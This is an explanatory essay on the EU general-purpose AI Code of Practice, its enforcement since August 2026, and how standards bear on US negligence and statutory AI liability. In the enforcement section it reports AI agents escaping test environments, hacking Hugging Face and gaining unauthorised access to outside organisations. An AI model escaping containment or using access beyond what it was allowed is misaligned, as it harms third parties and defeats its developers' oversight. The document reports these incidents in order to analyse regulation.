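The code's first list had 26 signatories, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). By September 2026 the list had 21, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it has to show by other means that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright.

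Meta refused to sign the code. It had told officials in a confidential paper that the second draft was "regulatory overreach". The Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek are not listed as signatories either. The Act still applies to any of these companies that offers a general-purpose model in the EU.

*AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, and that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. "Forcing" is too strong, because Meta did not sign and kept the right to comply in its own way. But a company that expects frequent questions from a regulator has a good reason to sign if that means fewer of them, much as a maker of face recognition systems has a good reason to follow a standard that lets it avoid assessment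 by a notified body.

### What signatories promise on safety

The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk, and turns Article 55 into ten commitments.

The model company would first write a Safety and Security Framework describing how it will manage systemic risk. The framework is due four weeks after the company notifies the Commission that its model qualifies, or two weeks before the model goes on the market, whichever is sooner. A company that already has a frontier safety framework can adapt it, but the code prescribes some of the contents, and the company must give the AI Office a copy.

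Next comes the risk assessment. Every signatory must consider four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. It must also look for other risks specific to its model. To analyse the hacking risk, the model company would

1. collect general information, such as reports of past attacks on industrial systems;
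2. evaluate the model, perhaps by having it attack a simulated gas network;
3. work out how a user's request could lead to real damage;
4. estimate how likely and how severe that damage is;
5. keep watching how people use the model after release.

The company then decides whether the risk is acceptable, using "systemic risk tiers" that it defined in advance. It might place the model in a low tier if the model can only explain known weaknesses in gas controllers, and in a high tier if a novice can use the model to take over the simulated network within a day. The company may go ahead only if it judges the risk acceptable with its safeguards in place. Otherwise it must add safeguards, restrict the model or hold the model back.

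The code requires the company to justify where it draws these lines but does not set them. Two companies could therefore find the same hacking ability in their models, reach opposite decisions about release, and both be following the code. A harmonised standard that left the lines to the provider would probably fail the Commission's check, which rejects wording that leaves a provider "room for arbitrary choices".

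The safeguards can include filtering the training data, monitoring what users ask and what the model answers, and giving other companies tools to reduce risks in their own products. The company must also protect the model against theft, because a thief could undo the training that makes it refuse harmful requests.

Before release, the company sends the AI Office a Model Report with the model's design, the risk assessment, and any reports from outside evaluators. The company must update the report if something, such as an accident or a new use of the model, seriously undermines its reasons for accepting the risk. It must publish summaries of its framework and reports only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, so the public may see much less.

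The code also requires the company to assign responsibility for risk within its organisation, and to provide enough staff, money, information and computing power to the people responsible. Providers seem to have found this hard to interpret. In October 2026, more than a year after the code appeared, the European Commission published a legal analysis of these clauses with a detailed checklist.

Finally, the company must report serious incidents by a deadline that depends on the harm. It has two days after learning that its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, such as a shutdown of the gas network. It has five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights or property. These deadlines are more precise than "without undue delay". But according to Latham & Watkins, the code leaves the criteria for reporting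 an incident partly open, so a company might miss a deadline because it did not think the incident was serious.

Signatories discuss such questions in a Signatory Taskforce, which the AI Office chairs. Its fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, dealt with the "marginal-risk" clauses in some frameworks, which let a developer change its safety approach if competitors release capable but potentially unsafe models. According to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*, the AI Office said developers should use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with safeguards. That position is sensible, because if every company could relax its limits when another did, the least careful developer would set the level of risk for all of them. But it is guidance, and the AI Office has yet to test it against a company that invokes such a clause.

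### Enforcement since August 2026

For the first year the Commission could do little more than ask providers to cooperate. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to use four powers, which Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, set out:

| Article | The Commission can |
|---|---|
| 91 | demand documents and information |
| 92 | evaluate a model and demand access to it |
| 93 | order a provider to comply or reduce a risk, and restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
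| 101 | impose a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

A company with a turnover of €10 billion could therefore face a fine of €300 million. The Commission can also fine a provider for giving misleading answers or refusing access to a model. Before ordering anything under Article 93, it will usually hold a "structured dialogue", in which the provider can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding. The Commission can still fine a provider that follows the code, but it must take commitments under the code into account when setting the amount.

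The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. More than 30 providers received one, and those with systemic-risk models had to answer extra questions about Article 55. The AI Office also opened channels for complaints, for whistleblowers and for companies that build on other companies' models. The gas developer could use the last channel if the model company withheld information it needed.

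By then there had been several serious incidents. An OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies have signed the code. In May, OpenAI's agents had also interacted with RubyGems, a service for sharing software, and OpenAI had not submitted the incident report that the Act required, according to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026). The duty to report already applied in May, though the Commission could not yet enforce it.

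In September a Commission spokesman said the EU could recall models "in extreme cases". In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the summary in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), both had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, did not name the companies but said the requests concerned security, external evaluation and monitoring of how people use models. By early December the Commission did not appear to have fined a provider or restricted a model.

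Four months is too short a time to judge a regulator, especially one that has to learn how these companies test their models. Staffing is a more lasting concern. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people when the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, thinks the legal powers are sufficient but that the AI Office needs more resources and political backing. The code helps a little, because signatories have to produce much of the evidence themselves and in a similar form.

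### Models that are still in testing

The outcome of the investigation may depend on whether the Act covers a model that its developer is still testing. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers argue that the incidents therefore fall outside it. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that the Act is product legislation built around ideas such as "placing on the market", and that there is no clear consensus about unreleased models.

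The Commission considers that the duties apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its main training run. Article 55 gives this view some support, because it requires providers to deal with systemic risks that may stem from a model's development as well as from its sale or use. The exemption also does not cover testing in real-world conditions. An agent that breaks into another company's servers is acting in the real world, but its developer did not mean to test it there, so either side could argue that the wording supports its position.

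The Commission probably has the better argument when the model later goes on sale in the EU, because a provider cannot sensibly assess a model's risks without considering what happened during its tests. Its case is weaker for a model that never leaves the laboratory. Signatories to the code have promised to manage risk throughout a model's life, but the code was not meant to extend the Act, so it cannot fill that gap. If the Act does not cover a test, a company that breaks its promise during the test may lose the benefits of the code without having broken the law.

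### Why there is no standard yet

The Commission has not requested standards for general-purpose models. The ten subjects in its June 2025 request all concern high-risk systems. Article 40 requires the Commission to request standards for high-risk systems "without undue delay", but standards for general-purpose models only "as applicable", so it has some freedom over the timing of the latter. The Commission decided to test the code first, according to MLex's *EU’s wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air*, and there is no sign that it has since changed its mind.

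Waiting also limits the Commission's other options, because it cannot write common specifications for frontier models until a request for a standard has failed. The Act did allow it to impose common rules if the code was late or inadequate, but the Commission has since endorsed the code.

### The code compared with a standard

The code took about ten months from the start of drafting to publication, and the Commission endorsed it three weeks later. EN 18286, the quality management standard, took about 41 months from request to citation. At that pace, if the Commission requested a standard for frontier models in January 2027, it would cite the standard in mid-2030. The code was easier to write, however, because it could leave choices to the provider that a standard has to settle.

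Who writes the text affects where companies have influence. In JTC 21, companies' own experts help write it. The AI Office chose independent chairs to write the code, which left a public institution responsible for the result. But companies could refuse to sign, and a code that no frontier developer signed would have been an embarrassment. A civil society participant told Corporate Europe Observatory that the drafters wanted to give the companies just enough to get them to sign. Companies can ignore a standard too, but the Commission can still cite it, and its legal effect does not depend on signatures.

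The presumption attached to a standard would give providers more legal certainty. Under the code, a company cannot be sure that its chosen risk tiers will satisfy the AI Office until officials have examined them. This uncertainty has some value for the public, though, because nobody yet knows which tests reliably show that a frontier model is safe, and a presumption based on a poor test would protect the companies that passed it.

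The code should also be easier to revise than a standard, since a new edition of a standard would have to go through the whole procedure again. That is slow for models whose abilities change within months. The AI Office must review the code at least every two years, so the first review is due by the summer of 2027, and the office can issue guidance in the meantime. The code appeared a year before the breakouts of summer 2026, and its drafters could now add, for instance, a limit on internet access during tests. But the Commission can only invite signatories to sign the updated text. A company can decline a stricter version, and any signatory may withdraw at any time.

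## How a standard becomes the measure of reasonable care in a negligence case

People harmed by a developer can sue it for negligence even if it has signed no code of practice and no statute requires it to follow a standard. A standard can still matter a great deal in such a case, because the court must judge how much care was reasonable and needs something to compare the developer's conduct with. This way for standards to gain legal force is especially important in the United States, which has no federal counterpart to the EU AI Act.

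American negligence law comes mainly from state judges' decisions and differs from state to state. Standards are mostly relevant to one of the four elements of negligence, breach, which a jury usually decides. Under California's model instruction, jurors must decide what a reasonably careful person would have done in the same situation, but the instruction includes no method for working that out.

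### Weighing a precaution against a risk

The best-known method of judging reasonable care comes from a shipping accident. In January 1944 the barge Anna C broke loose in New York harbour, struck a tanker and sank with her cargo of flour. Nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept her afloat, but nobody knew she was leaking because her attendant had gone ashore the day before. Her owner sought compensation, and the other companies involved argued that the owner had been careless too.

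In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), Judge Learned Hand of the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, explained that leaving out a precaution is careless if its burden (B) is less than the probability of the accident (P) multiplied by the size of the resulting loss (L). The case concerned a barge that sank with nobody on board. Hand concluded that somebody should have been on board during working hours, so the barge's owner had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking.

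When a precaution reduces a risk without removing it, its cost should be compared with the amount by which it lowers the expected loss. Suppose the company whose model underlies the gas system could pay $2 million to test whether the model helps amateurs break into industrial controllers. A successful attack on many gas networks would cost $5 billion, and the test would lower its probability from 0.2% to 0.1%. The expected loss would fall from $10 million to $5 million, a reduction larger than the cost of the test, so skipping the test would be careless. A second $2 million test that lowered the probability only from 0.1% to 0.08% would reduce the expected loss by $1 million, so a reasonable company could skip it.

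The formula is hard to apply to a frontier model because nobody knows these probabilities. One expert might estimate that the first test lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points and another by 0.001 points. On the second estimate, the test reduces expected harm by only $50,000, so skipping it is reasonable. Jurors have no good way to choose between the two experts. Hand offered the algebra only to make the idea clearer.

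A published standard helps a jury decide whether a developer took reasonable care. If a committee of engineers recommended a test, people in the field knew of the risk, thought the test practicable and presumably considered it worth the cost. But the jury cannot learn from the standard how large the risk was for the developer's particular model.

### Custom and the tugs without radios

In March 1928 two tugs, the Montrose and the Hooper, were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale sank one barge from each tow. The government weather bureau had broadcast a warning, but the tugs did not receive it because the only radios on board, the masters' own, did not work. Four other tows had taken shelter after hearing an earlier forecast.

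In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand held that a tug owner was not excused for failing to supply radios just because only one shipping line supplied them to its tugs. He accepted that common practice is usually reasonable, but wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a new device, so the courts must have the last word. A good radio was cheap, fairly reliable and the only way to learn of some dangers.

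Lawyers mostly cite *The T.J. Hooper* for the proposition that an entire industry can be negligent. The court did not need to go that far, because the industry had no custom about radios. Some tugs had them and some did not. Hand wrote that in such a case a court can at least say that the careful operators were right and the others "too slack". This narrower point may matter more for AI, because a precaution that two or three developers take could count against the rest long before it becomes common.

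The modern rule appears in the Restatement (Third) of Torts, a summary of American law. Its publisher, the American Law Institute, is a private body of judges, lawyers and professors, so courts are free to reject the Restatement, but they often follow it. Under section 13, as Open Casebook quotes it, following custom is evidence that a person was not negligent "but does not preclude a finding of negligence". Departing from custom in a way that increases risk is also evidence of negligence, but does not require the jury to find negligence.

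Evidence of custom can still change the result. In *Ludman v. Davenport Assumption High School* (2017), a player injured at a school's baseball field won a verdict against the school. The Iowa Supreme Court agreed that the school owed him a duty of care and that there was enough evidence to support the verdict. But it ordered a new trial, partly because the trial judge had excluded the school's evidence of custom.

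Medicine is the main exception. Doctors generally meet their duty if they follow the accepted practice of their profession, so professional custom comes close to setting the standard of care.

### Private standards in front of a jury

Unlike a custom, which is what firms do, a standard may recommend something that hardly anyone does. The homeowner's lawyer therefore cannot simply give the jury the standard and ask for a verdict. An expert witness normally has to explain what it requires and why it applies to this kind of gas system.

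Hurwitz and Lu (2026), in *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation*, surveyed how courts use standards as evidence in reported decisions. They found that following a standard almost never decides a case, and that departing from one rarely does so by itself. Judges ask what the standard is supposed to prove, whether it applies to the defendant and the risk at issue, and whether it reflects what people knew at the time. The main dispute is often whether the standard would help or mislead the jury. The sample was fairly small and excludes unreported decisions, so it is better evidence of how judges reason than of how often standards decide cases.

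Two decisions show how a voluntary standard can count for or against a defendant. In *Linden v. CNH America* (2012), a federal appeals court accepted that jurors could consider a standard from the engineering association SAE when deciding whether a manufacturer had been negligent, but failure to meet the standard did not by itself prove negligence. In *Palmer v. Lakeside Wellness Center* (2011), Nebraska's highest court allowed compliance with a standard from the standards organisation ASTM to count in the defendant's favour.

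Some states instruct jurors that compliance with a standard does not settle whether a defendant was negligent. Under New Jersey's *Civil Model Jury Charge 510H Standards* (2017), compliance with an industry standard "does not, of itself, absolve the defendant from liability". New Mexico's instruction, published by NMOneSource, describes compliance with industry or government standards as evidence of ordinary care that "is not conclusive".

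There are good reasons for this arrangement, although it looks unfair that defendants seem to lose by ignoring a standard but can't be sure of winning by following it. If the gas developer skipped a recommended test, it makes sense to ask why, and the developer may have a good answer, such as a better test. If it ran the test, it still knew that this town had unusually old sensors, which the committee that wrote the standard may not have foreseen, and a reasonable firm acts on what it knows. The problem Hand identified also matters here, because if compliance were a complete defence, an industry could lower its own liability by writing undemanding standards. This is a serious concern when companies employ many of the people on the committees.

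Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, think that courts generally treat failure to meet safety standards and best practices as strong evidence of negligence. This is compatible with Hurwitz and Lu's finding, though it sounds more severe. A departure from a standard can influence a jury without winning the case, because the claimant must also show that the standard applied and that following it would have prevented the harm.

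Hurwitz and Lu suspect that AI standards will carry less weight than older ones. Car safety standards recorded what engineers had learned over decades of crashes and lawsuits, while AI standards are appearing before much comparable experience exists. *The T.J. Hooper* supports this point, since a custom deserves respect largely because it reflects what many people have learned. Hurwitz and Lu expect AI standards to serve mainly as a starting point for expert witnesses. A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, for instance, would help a developer show that it reviewed its risks, but a jury would still want to know what the developer did about them.

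### When a statute adopts the standard

A standard has much more force in a negligence case if a law requires people to follow it, because the claimant may then be able to rely on negligence per se. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (3d) on Torts* (2010) sets two main conditions for this: the statute must be designed to prevent the type of accident that happened, and the victim must belong to the group it protects.

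Suppose a state requires gas-control software to pass the false-reading test in order to prevent explosions and fires. If the developer skips the test and a house burns down, the homeowner can rely on the doctrine. But if the legislature required the test only to ensure accurate bills, the homeowner cannot, because a fire is not the type of harm the statute was meant to prevent.

The developer may also have an excuse. In *Tedla v. Ellman* (1939), two people walked on the side of a highway that a New York statute prohibited, because traffic was much heavier on the other side. New York's highest court refused to treat them as negligent, since obeying the rule would have put them in more danger. The Restatement also excuses someone who tries with reasonable care to comply.

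Negligence per se does not apply to a purely voluntary standard, but it can apply once a legislature or agency makes the standard binding, for example by incorporating it by reference. An American railway trade association wrote technical standards for couplers and brakes, and federal law later adopted some of them. States differ on how far violating an agency regulation, rather than a statute, counts as negligence per se, and some treat any violation only as evidence of negligence.

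The adopted text must also be specific enough for a court to tell whether someone has violated it. Hurwitz and Lu contrast a law requiring headlights at night, which courts readily use as the standard of care, with a general duty to provide a safe workplace, which only informs their judgment. A law that told AI developers to follow NIST's risk framework would be closer to the workplace duty. In *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (2024), the law professor Bryan Choi points out that the framework lists broad principles such as safety and fairness but leaves the choice of metrics and thresholds to human judgment. A claimant would struggle to prove that a developer had violated it.

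Meeting a statutory standard does not normally protect the defendant, because the statute sets only a minimum. The two main exceptions are defences that a legislature writes into the law and preemption, in which federal law displaces state negligence claims. The Supreme Court held in 2008 that federal approval of a high-risk medical device blocks certain state claims about its safety. A year later it held that federal approval of a drug's label does not have the same effect. AI developers should not count on preemption unless Congress clearly provides for it.

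An American claimant could probably use EN 18286 only as ordinary evidence, with an expert to explain it to the jury. Hurwitz and Lu compare Article 40 of the AI Act with *Brown v. Shyne* (1926), in which a patient was injured by an unlicensed practitioner and New York's highest court held that the missing licence did not in itself prove careless treatment. In the same way, a developer that ignores a harmonised standard but meets a comparable one may have been careful. The claimant's argument is weaker than the patient's in *Brown* because the AI Act does not require anyone to use harmonised standards, so the developer has not broken the law by ignoring one.

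### Suing the body that wrote the standard

A developer that followed a poor standard, or a person harmed as a result, might blame the body that wrote it, and American courts have occasionally held such bodies liable. In *Snyder v. American Association of Blood Banks* (1996), a case brought by a man who had contracted HIV from a transfusion, New Jersey's highest court held that the association owed him a duty of care because blood banks and regulators relied heavily on its standards. The court upheld a verdict that the association had been negligent in failing to recommend a screening test. In *Meneely v. S.R. Smith* (2000), a Washington appeals court upheld a verdict against the National Spa and Pool Institute, a trade association, after a teenager was paralysed while diving into a pool that met its standard.

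Other courts have refused to find a duty. In 1987, a New Jersey trial court decided that the same pool institute owed an injured diver no duty because it could not force its members to follow its standards. The results seem to depend on how much control the body has over those who use its standards and whether it knew of the danger. A court could more easily hold a body liable if the body also inspects or certifies products.

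The closest parallel in AI is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-backed group that aims to identify best practices for frontier models. If its members treated its recommendations as the measure of safety, and the forum knew that a recommendation was inadequate, the pool cases would be a useful precedent for a victim. ISO committees are more distant from any particular accident, and NIST is part of the federal government, which has broad immunity for policy choices.

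A standards committee that fears liability may describe management processes, which rarely cause an accident on their own, instead of setting the numerical limits that would be most useful to engineers.

### Can a few frontier frameworks make a custom?

Frontier safety frameworks differ from ordinary standards because each developer writes its own. Whether they amount to a custom depends on how specific the claimant's argument is.

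There is a reasonable case that an industry custom exists at a general level. The leading developers test new models for dangerous capabilities before release and add safeguards against misuse, and most have promised to do so in the European code of practice. A developer that released a powerful model with no such testing would be departing from what its peers do. It could object that the others signed the code to satisfy a European regulator, but their motive doesn't change the fact that they follow the practice.

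In *Trimarco v. Klein* (1982), a case about shower-door glass, New York's highest court said that a custom need not be universal but must be fairly well defined. Pre-release testing probably meets that condition, but no particular risk threshold does, since even the European code lets each company set its own.

Under *The T.J. Hooper*, though, a claimant may not need to prove a custom, since it can be enough that some companies took an effective and affordable precaution. Some frameworks let a developer relax its safeguards if competitors do. If every company did so, the custom would weaken, but under the same rule a court could still find all of them negligent.

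Choi sees reasons to expect more agreement on good practice, because there are few leading developers and they use similar methods, unlike ordinary software firms, which have never agreed on what good practice is. But he finds the early AI standards too vague to produce much agreement by themselves.

### The price of a stricter policy

Claimants can also compare a company's conduct with its own rules. In *Wal-Mart Stores v. Wright* (2002), a shopper slipped on a puddle, and the trial judge told jurors that the company's store manual, which had rules on spills, was evidence of the care Wal-Mart itself recognised as ordinary. Indiana's highest court ordered a new trial. A company may choose to be more careful than the law requires, and the court did not want to discourage that by turning the company's best practices into its legal duty.

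Many courts nevertheless let jurors hear about internal policies as part of the evidence, which can discourage companies from promising more than the minimum. Suppose one gas developer promises to test 30 kinds of sensor fault and tests 25, while a competitor promises ten and tests ten. The first developer has been more careful, but only the first has a broken promise that a lawyer can read out in court. Its policy is also evidence that it knew about the five remaining faults and thought testing for them was practicable.

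*Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 article by the Yale law professor Ramakrishnan, describes a broader version of this problem. A company that investigates and discloses its risks can cite its diligence as proof of reasonable care. But it also creates evidence that its product caused harm and that it knew of the danger, which may expose it to punitive damages, an extra award meant to punish. Ramakrishnan thinks this is especially worrying for frontier AI, because society relies on the developers themselves to identify the risks.

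Negligence law also gives developers reasons to adopt a framework. A developer that follows a good framework has a written record to show the jury, and one without a framework may have to explain why its competitors saw a need for one. The most likely effect is therefore on the wording, because companies have reason to publish frameworks but also to make their commitments hard to break by adding phrases such as "where appropriate". Courts can reduce the incentive to write vaguely by following the Indiana approach, and legislatures can limit it by requiring companies to publish certain commitments.

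A promise can also matter if somebody relies on it. Courts sometimes hold that a company that takes on a safety task for others must perform it carefully. If the model company told the gas developer that it screened for attacks on industrial systems, and the developer dropped its own screening as a result, a careless failure by the model company could support a claim.

### What AI plaintiffs have argued so far

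Most of the AI lawsuits have not reached the stage where a court decides what reasonable care requires. The three cases below reached very different stages.

| Case | What the plaintiffs alleged | What happened in court |
|---|---|---|
| Garcia v. Character Technologies | A chatbot without adequate safeguards contributed to a 14-year-old's suicide | The judge refused to dismiss the case in 2025; the parties agreed to settle in January 2026 |
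| Raine v. OpenAI | OpenAI cut short its safety testing, and its chatbot encouraged a teenager's suicide | OpenAI denied carelessness in its answer of November 2025 |
| Benavides v. Tesla | Tesla overstated what its driver-assistance system could do and lacked safeguards | The judge admitted a technical standard; in August 2025 the jury awarded more than $240 million |

Megan Garcia sued Character.AI and Google over the death of her son. A judge allowed claims including negligence to go forward, a ruling that AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025) described as a possible sign of further challenges. When deciding whether claims can proceed, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so the ruling does not establish that either company was careless. The parties have since settled this case and four related ones, so it will not produce such a finding.

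In *Raine*, the family alleges that OpenAI moved up the release of GPT-4o to beat Google by a day and squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into a week. They also allege that its chief executive overruled safety staff who wanted more time. These allegations resemble a claim that the company departed from its own policy. In a later case, a bank acting for the estate of a woman killed by her son alleged that Microsoft had approved the same release through a joint safety board, knowing the testing was incomplete. No jury has accepted any of these allegations.

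OpenAI replied in *Raine* that GPT-4o had passed thorough testing, including on mental health, and pointed to the safety scorecard it had published. Ramakrishnan found no case in which a developer defended itself by saying that nobody could have predicted or prevented the model's behaviour. The developers all said they had taken reasonable precautions, which suggests that future trials will compare their testing with that of other companies and with whatever standards exist by then.

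The clearest ruling on a standard comes from *Benavides*, a product liability case about a fatal crash. Tesla wanted to cite SAE J3016, which sorts automated driving into levels, to show that its system was a type that drivers must always supervise. The plaintiffs argued that this would unfairly prejudice the jury, but the judge allowed it. The jury still found Tesla partly responsible. The case shows that a defendant can cite a voluntary standard in court and still be found liable, but it is weak evidence about safety standards in general because J3016 defines terms and does not set how safe a car must be. Juries also rarely explain their verdicts, so it is unclear how much the standard influenced this one.

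Hurwitz and Lu concluded in 2026 that courts had adopted few of the new AI standards. A ruling on whether a company takes reasonable care by following NIST's framework or its own frontier framework would be much more informative than any of these cases.

### Is reasonable care the right test?

Some scholars would give standards a much smaller role by replacing the negligence test with strict liability, under which a defendant pays for the harm it causes even if it took every reasonable precaution. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil compares frontier AI with blasting near houses or keeping a tiger, which the law treats as abnormally dangerous and subject to strict liability. If courts applied that rule to frontier models, the model company could not defend itself by proving that it had met a standard.

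Weil's argument against negligence, as Ramakrishnan reports it, has two main parts. First, courts in negligence cases examine the precautions a company takes while carrying on an activity, and tend not to consider whether it should carry on the activity at all. If a model does something dangerous that current science could not have predicted or prevented, the claimant may have no omitted precaution to point to. Second, a claimant who proves that the company skipped a test must also prove that the test would have prevented the harm, which is difficult when nobody fully understands how the model works.

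Ramakrishnan disagrees on both points. Courts can treat the decision to release a product as careless in itself, as Pennsylvania's highest court did for drugs that are too harmful for anyone to use. He doubts that a jury would be impressed by a company that released a model it knew it could not control. On causation, he notes that courts have often relaxed the burden of proof when it would be unfairly hard to meet. For example, when a product lacked a warning, many courts presume that the victim would have heeded one.

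Ramakrishnan thinks negligence liability helps a company's lawyers argue for good practice, because they can tell executives that matching or exceeding best practice will improve the company's chances in court. Under strict liability that argument mostly disappears, because good practice helps only if it prevents the accident. This is a strong point in favour of standards, though it assumes that the best practices are worth following. To help claimants, Ramakrishnan would let a jury infer carelessness when a model behaves in a clearly unacceptable way, such as encouraging suicide, without further proof of what the company did wrong.

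Choi would keep the focus on the people who build the systems, but he considers holding them to a standard of customary care, like doctors and lawyers, whose conduct is acceptable if it follows a recognised school of practice. He thinks this arguably suits a field in which experts still disagree. Standards would then become much more powerful, since following an accepted one would usually be a defence. The danger is that, with so few frontier developers, each company's framework could count as a school of its own. Choi responds that courts could still condemn obviously unacceptable practices, and he suggests drawing up lists of them.

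His longer article, *AI Malpractice* (2024), is less favourable to developers than that proposal suggests. It concludes that strict liability is preferable in the near term, and a reviewer in Jotwell, a journal in which law professors discuss each other's work, agrees. Choi's and Weil's positions are therefore closer for now than the usual contrast between negligence and strict liability implies.

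RAND's *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages*, a 2024 primer that Ramakrishnan wrote with Gregory Smith and Conor Downey, mainly describes existing law. Besides negligence, it covers product liability, abnormally dangerous activities and public nuisance, a claim for harm to the community at large. A company could face several of these claims at once, and a standard helps more against some than others. Van der Merwe and colleagues advise developers that substantial precautions make an accident less likely, and also make a court less likely to find the developer careless if one happens.

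Courts have identified failures of reasonable care in cases about stolen data, even though software developers have never agreed on a standard of care. Fathom, an organisation that works on AI governance, points out that claimants in these cases rely on specific failures, such as having no firewall or ignoring a known vulnerability. A jury can recognise those without a complete theory of good software. Sceptics doubt that courts can identify reasonable care in AI development, and the policy writer Dean Ball argues in Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* that it is hard to say what the standard of care for software is. A jury could probably recognise carelessness in a frontier developer that ran no tests, but it would find it much harder to judge one that ran ten tests when a competitor ran twelve.

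The American Law Institute now has a project on AI liability, described on The ALI Adviser's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* page. Its Restatements have shaped how judges treat custom and statutes, so its conclusions about AI standards could influence courts across the country well before most states' highest courts have heard a case about them.

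## Statutes that reward following a standard or enforce a company's own promises

A developer that followed a published standard can rarely predict how much weight a jury will give that. American states have tried to settle the question in advance through statutes. Some reward firms for following a named standard, and several newer ones penalise AI developers that break their own published safety policies. These laws have changed quickly. Colorado, for example, repealed its AI Act in May 2026, before it had applied to anyone.

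### Ohio's defence for data breaches

Ohio's 2018 data breach law is the usual model for statutes that reward following a standard. It gives a business "an affirmative defense" to tort claims alleging that poor security led to a breach of personal data. To qualify, the business needs a written cybersecurity programme that "reasonably conforms" to a framework listed in the statute. These include NIST's *Cybersecurity Framework*, which is separate from its AI framework, and the ISO/IEC 27000 family of security standards.

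The defendant has to prove an affirmative defence. Suppose a shop leaks its customers' card details, and a customer proves that the shop carelessly ignored a known software flaw. The shop can still defeat the claim by proving that its programme as a whole reasonably conformed to NIST's framework. The defence works against private plaintiffs, who are the most likely to sue after a data breach, but it does not cover claims for breach of contract. A business that ignores the list breaks no rule, because the legislature stated that it was not creating a minimum standard.

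The programme must also suit the size of the business and the sensitivity of its data. When a listed framework changes, the business has a year to update its programme.

Courts have had few occasions to apply the defence, so its value is uncertain. NIST's framework is flexible enough that two experts could easily disagree about whether a programme reasonably conforms to it, and the business might then need the trial it hoped to avoid. Other states offer smaller rewards. Connecticut's 2021 law removes only punitive damages, as does a 2025 Texas law for businesses with fewer than 250 employees. Victims in those states can still recover their losses, which seems fairer when the standard is this loose.

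### Colorado's vanished defence and Texas's narrow one

Colorado's AI Act of 2024, SB 24-205, applied a similar idea to AI. It required companies whose systems made important decisions about people, such as who gets a job or a loan, to use reasonable care to prevent discrimination. A developer that met the Act's specific duties would have had a rebuttable presumption that it used reasonable care. A company that had broken the Act would have had a defence if it proved that it had found and cured the violation itself and otherwise complied with NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, ISO/IEC 42001 or an equivalent.

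Both protections applied only when the state's attorney general sued, so neither would have applied if a rejected job applicant had brought a claim under another law.

Colorado's legislature postponed the state's AI Act from February to June 2026 and then replaced it on 14 May (LawFuel, *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act*, 2026). The new law, SB 26-189, is narrower and takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Zweifel-Keegan, *A view from DC*, 2026). A bank's duties under it include telling customers when AI affects a decision about them, showing them the data behind a refusal and letting them correct mistakes (Crosman, *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*, 2026).

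Following a risk framework does much less to show that a company has met duties like these. An official can check whether a bank sent a notice without asking how it manages risk. A company that adopted NIST's framework to qualify for the old defence may not get the same protection under the new law.

The new law may not have much effect at first. xAI challenged the old Act in court in April, and enforcement was still suspended in October (Mills, 2026, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*). The attorney general scheduled a hearing on detailed rules for 26 October. Business groups asked him to reconsider his draft and complained about the short time to prepare (Law360, *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*).

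The Texas law, HB 149, has applied since 1 January 2026 and refers to NIST. It prohibits a short list of practices, including developing a system that intentionally aims to encourage suicide or crime. Only the attorney general can enforce it, and a company has 60 days to cure a violation before the attorney general can sue. The penalty for a violation that cannot be cured is $80,000 to $200,000.

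Under Texas law, a company is not liable for a violation it discovers through an internal review if it "substantially complies" with the latest version of NIST's generative AI profile or another recognised framework. Discovering the violation through outside feedback or adversarial testing also counts. The law presumes that companies used reasonable care, so the state must prove that they did not.

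These protections are less generous than they look, because most of the prohibitions require intent. A company that built a system to encourage suicide would presumably know this before any internal review, and a merely careless company has usually not broken the law, so it has little need of the defence. The Texas protections also cover only cases that the attorney general brings under that law, so they do not help a company that a family sues for negligence.

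### Making developers keep their promises

For frontier models, legislators have mostly required developers to write their own safety rules and follow them. California came first with SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025. New York followed in December with the RAISE Act and amended it in 2026 to resemble California's law. Illinois enacted SB 315 on 7 July 2026, according to Latham & Watkins.

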